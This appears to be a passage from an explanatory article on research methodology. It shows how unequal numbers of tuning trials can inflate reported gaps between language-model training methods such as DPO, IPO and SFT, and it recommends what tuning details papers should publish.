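The new method and IPO had 48 trials each, DPO had 6, and SFT had at most one. DPO still beat IPO, so extra tuning doesn't explain its lead. The SFT score comes from another group's software, which could shift it by several points. DPO did best at the highest of its three learning rates, and the new method did best at a rate that wasn't tested for DPO. Choosing the best runs by their scores on the test questions also added some selection bias to every tuned score.

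For the bonus, m(48) is 2.23, so σ is about 8.9 / 4.46, or 2.0 points. Since m(6) is 1.27, the new method's 42 extra trials are worth about 1.9 points against DPO. The actual gap is 2.4. If the two methods were identical, a gap at least that large would still turn up about four times in ten. The claim that the new method beats DPO is therefore unproven, and a few DPO runs at higher learning rates would be the obvious next experiment. (The normal formula tends to overstate the bonus in a long sweep, so the new method may deserve a little more credit than this.)

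The comparison with IPO is much stronger. Both methods had the same number of trials and the same learning rates, and IPO's best rate was not at either end of the range. Two identical methods with this spread would differ by 3.3 points or more only once or twice in a hundred comparisons. The 6.5-point lead over SFT is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. The extra trials could account for 4.5 points if SFT's inherited setting was average, and for more if it was bad.

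If a paper doesn't report the spread, a reader can divide the gap by m(n₁) − m(n₂) to find the σ at which extra trials would explain the whole gap. For DPO here, that is 2.4 / 0.96, or 2.5 points. If similar sweeps elsewhere have spreads of that size, the reader has good reason to doubt that the gap reflects a better method.

### What to publish

A paper can describe its tuning well in less than a page. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) gives the range for each tuned hyperparameter, tunes its own method and every baseline within those ranges using four seeds, and reruns the chosen settings with ten new seeds. It also states which tasks it tuned on. On one benchmark, it chose each setting using two of every five related tasks and applied it to all five. On another, where the tasks differed more, it tuned each task separately.

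A group comparing training methods should publish:

- the range and scale searched for each hyperparameter, how the group chose them, and whether any best value lay at an edge
- the number of trials, the compute and any live episodes for each method, including failed runs and an estimate of development runs
- a file with the configuration, seed and score of every trial
- the expected-best curve for each method, with a confidence band
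- the metric and data used to choose the winner, and the winner's score for each new seed on unused test data
- the source of every baseline score that the group did not produce itself
- for several tasks, the score with separate tuning and the score with one common setting
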